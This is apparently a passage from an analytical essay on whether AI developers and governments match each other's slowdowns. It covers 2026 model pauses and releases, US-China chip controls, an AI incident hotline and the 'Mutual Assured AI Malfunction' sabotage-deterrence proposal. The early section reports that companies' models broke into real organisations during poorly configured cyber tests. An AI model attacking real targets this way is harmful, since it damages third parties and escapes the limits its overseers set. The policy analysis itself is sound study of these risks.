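Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes the company's first partial pause. Most of the later dates for Anthropic's models come from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article by Tech Trenches. The count of Google's releases comes from a Freedom Bunker article, a weak source that is hostile to Amodei's proposal.

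| Date in 2026 | Developer | Held back | Released or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for deployment; largest run on hold | |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier training environments for several weeks | |
| 1 September | Anthropic | | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | | GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers first |
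| 22 September | Anthropic | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | |
| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra (date of the press report) | |
| 30 September | Google | | Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by more than a month | |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | | Four Gemini 4 models |
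| 5 November | OpenAI | | GPT-6 Cyber |
| 9 November | Anthropic | | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models; same pretraining delay, now from November to January | |

Anthropic's announcement of 31 August looks like a response to OpenAI's thirteen days earlier, but Anthropic had its own reason to act. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both companies had seen their models attack real targets, and each might have paused even without the other.

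The next day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which 9to5Mac covered in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (September 2026). Anthropic appears to have exploited OpenAI's pause if one looks only at releases, but to have matched it if one looks only at training.

Within days of OpenAI's second pause, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026), and it kept releasing models into November. Anthropic instead put off its next training run. According to Tech Trenches, the company disclosed in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" chosen to delay. The decision could have been a response to OpenAI's pause, but Amodei had already called for slower progress by then, and he attributes the delay to the need for better security and alignment.

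In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rivals would have gained that much just by keeping to their schedules, so the loss isn't evidence that they sped up.

### How much Anthropic gave up

To estimate a slope, we need the size of both the first move and the response. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept to their schedules, six weeks would use up 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of that size.

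The actual loss of progress could be smaller. Small-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports, so Anthropic may make up some of it later. The loss could also be larger, since Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. The delay may also last past January if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its security and alignment by then.

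Tech Trenches raises the more basic doubt that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The article accepts that something probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay, although it gives only a rough length.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making later ones more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The wait Anthropic has adopted alone is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. We would expect this from a company whose willingness to slow down depends on whether its rivals do, though Anthropic may simply have wanted to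 start with a short trial.

Investors' reactions could show whether slowing down hurts a company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7 per cent, but points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that same day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

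OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay within hours. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This was another proposal for common limits, and OpenAI did not announce a six-week delay to its own next model. The speed of the reply suggests that OpenAI had prepared much of it beforehand.

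The pledges on embedded evaluators are easier to check, because each company either lets the evaluators in or does not. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and several companies signed in September, encourages similar steps across the industry. OpenAI's account of 18 November has sections on containing models, monitoring them inside the company, protecting against misuse and reporting incidents. No heading mentions embedded evaluators, but that is weak evidence about whether Altman has kept his promise.

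More moves may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a roadmap in which Anthropic treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from each model's safety.

### Chips and minerals

The dispute over AI chips is the longest chain of moves and responses between the American and Chinese governments that concerns AI directly. These are its main steps:

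1. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
2. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the slower A800 and H800 to fall below the limits, and went on selling to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.
3. In October 2023 the department changed the limits so that they covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.
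4. In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and added about 140 organisations to its trade blacklist. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into electronics and weapons.
5. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 without a licence, and in July it said that it would grant licences after all. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.
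6. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which go into magnets and electronics. In November both governments suspended these measures for a year.
7. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

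Nvidia, an American company, was the first to respond to the 2022 controls. It wanted to sell as much as the rules allowed, so it designed its next chip around each new limit. A model with only two governments as actors would have left this out, and would probably have overestimated how much the first controls reduced China's supply.

China responded within a day in December 2024, which is among the clearest signs of retaliation in the public record. But officials must have prepared the ban earlier, and China had required licences for gallium and germanium exports since August 2023. The response was also in minerals rather than AI, so a researcher who measured only how fast Chinese laboratories worked would have found no reaction that day, even though the ban did real harm.

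The fifth step shows why one slope can't describe this dispute. China discouraged purchases of the H20 when the chip returned, perhaps because three years of restrictions had convinced officials that American chips were an unreliable supply. With a single slope, China would have resisted tighter controls and welcomed looser ones. Withdrawing a hostile move may not restore a rival's earlier behaviour.

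China's government set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls started, so not all of the country's investment in its own chips is a response to them. The controls may have made the effort larger or more urgent, and a slope would measure the size of that effect.

Chip controls matter to the argument about slowing AI mainly because they limit how far Chinese developers can speed up while American ones hold back. Amodei's plan combines pacing with controls for this reason. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would strengthen the controls. But Chinese officials may interpret a slowdown with tighter controls as an attempt to lock in an American lead. In Jervis's spiral model, that would make them less willing to slow down.

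Lifland doubts that controls and a domestic slowdown would be enough. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that. If he is right, the United States would need China to slow down too, because otherwise China would catch up before the risk was that small.

### A hotline and a threat of sabotage

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced an agreement with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. In his essay at the end of September, Amodei applauded the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but did not mention any agreed limit on development.

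Even without such a limit, a hotline could help by giving each government a way to explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. But it doesn't let either side verify that the other has stopped training, so it does little for the monitoring that matched stopping depends on.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on the threat of sabotage instead. They argue that a state which sees a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Since each state knows this, none should try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To stabilise it, they propose making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from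 cities.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticize the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), as does Peter Wildeford in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Critics' main doubts include whether states could detect a dangerous project in time, whether they could agree on what counts as one, and whether an attack would delay it much.

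A small calculation shows why the last of these matters. Suppose a state gains 100 if it races to dominance undisturbed and loses 60 if a rival sabotages it successfully. The rival loses 80 if the race succeeds, and expects to lose 30 from retaliation if it attacks.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 37.5% | The rival doesn't attack, so the first state races |
| 37.5% to 62.5% | The rival attacks, but the first state races anyway |
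| Above 62.5% | The first state expects to lose by racing, so it holds back |

A middling chance of successful sabotage is the worst case, because it leads to both a race and an attack. States could end up there by dispersing and hardening their data centres, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. Poor visibility also weakens deterrence. If the rival notices only 60 per cent of secret projects, the chance of successful sabotage can't exceed 60 per cent, so with these numbers the threat never deters a secret race.

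Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that the stakes would be much larger than in this example. If the first state would lose 300 instead of 60 in a failed race, a chance of successful sabotage above 25 per cent would deter it. No government has openly tested the threat, so the argument depends on guesses about those stakes and how well sabotage would work.

### Why these cases don't give a slope

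Google released four Gemini 4 models in about a month after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but we don't know how many it would have released otherwise. It may have planned three and added one to take advantage of OpenAI's absence, planned five and held one back, or planned four and ignored OpenAI. All three explanations fit the public record, but Google's response to OpenAI's releases would have a negative slope in the first case, a positive slope in the second and a zero slope in the third.

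Long lead times make it even harder to tell whether a company is responding to a rival's pause. Pretraining, later training and safety tests can take months, so most of what a company releases within a few weeks of the pause was already under way. The first model the pause could influence may not come out until the following year. By then there will have been other pauses, new laws and new incidents, and nobody will be able to tell which of these events the company was responding to.

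There are also few cases. OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all the pauses, and both had recent break-ins by their own models to worry about. It is hard to learn much from only two governments, one of which changed its chip policy twice between April and July 2025.

Better evidence would require a record of what companies planned before a rival moved. Forecasters could publish expected release dates for each developer every month, and researchers could check whether those dates shifted after an unexpected pause. Evaluators embedded in a company could do more, because with access like an employee's they might see its training schedule before and after a rival's announcement. They might then report whether the schedule changed without revealing it.
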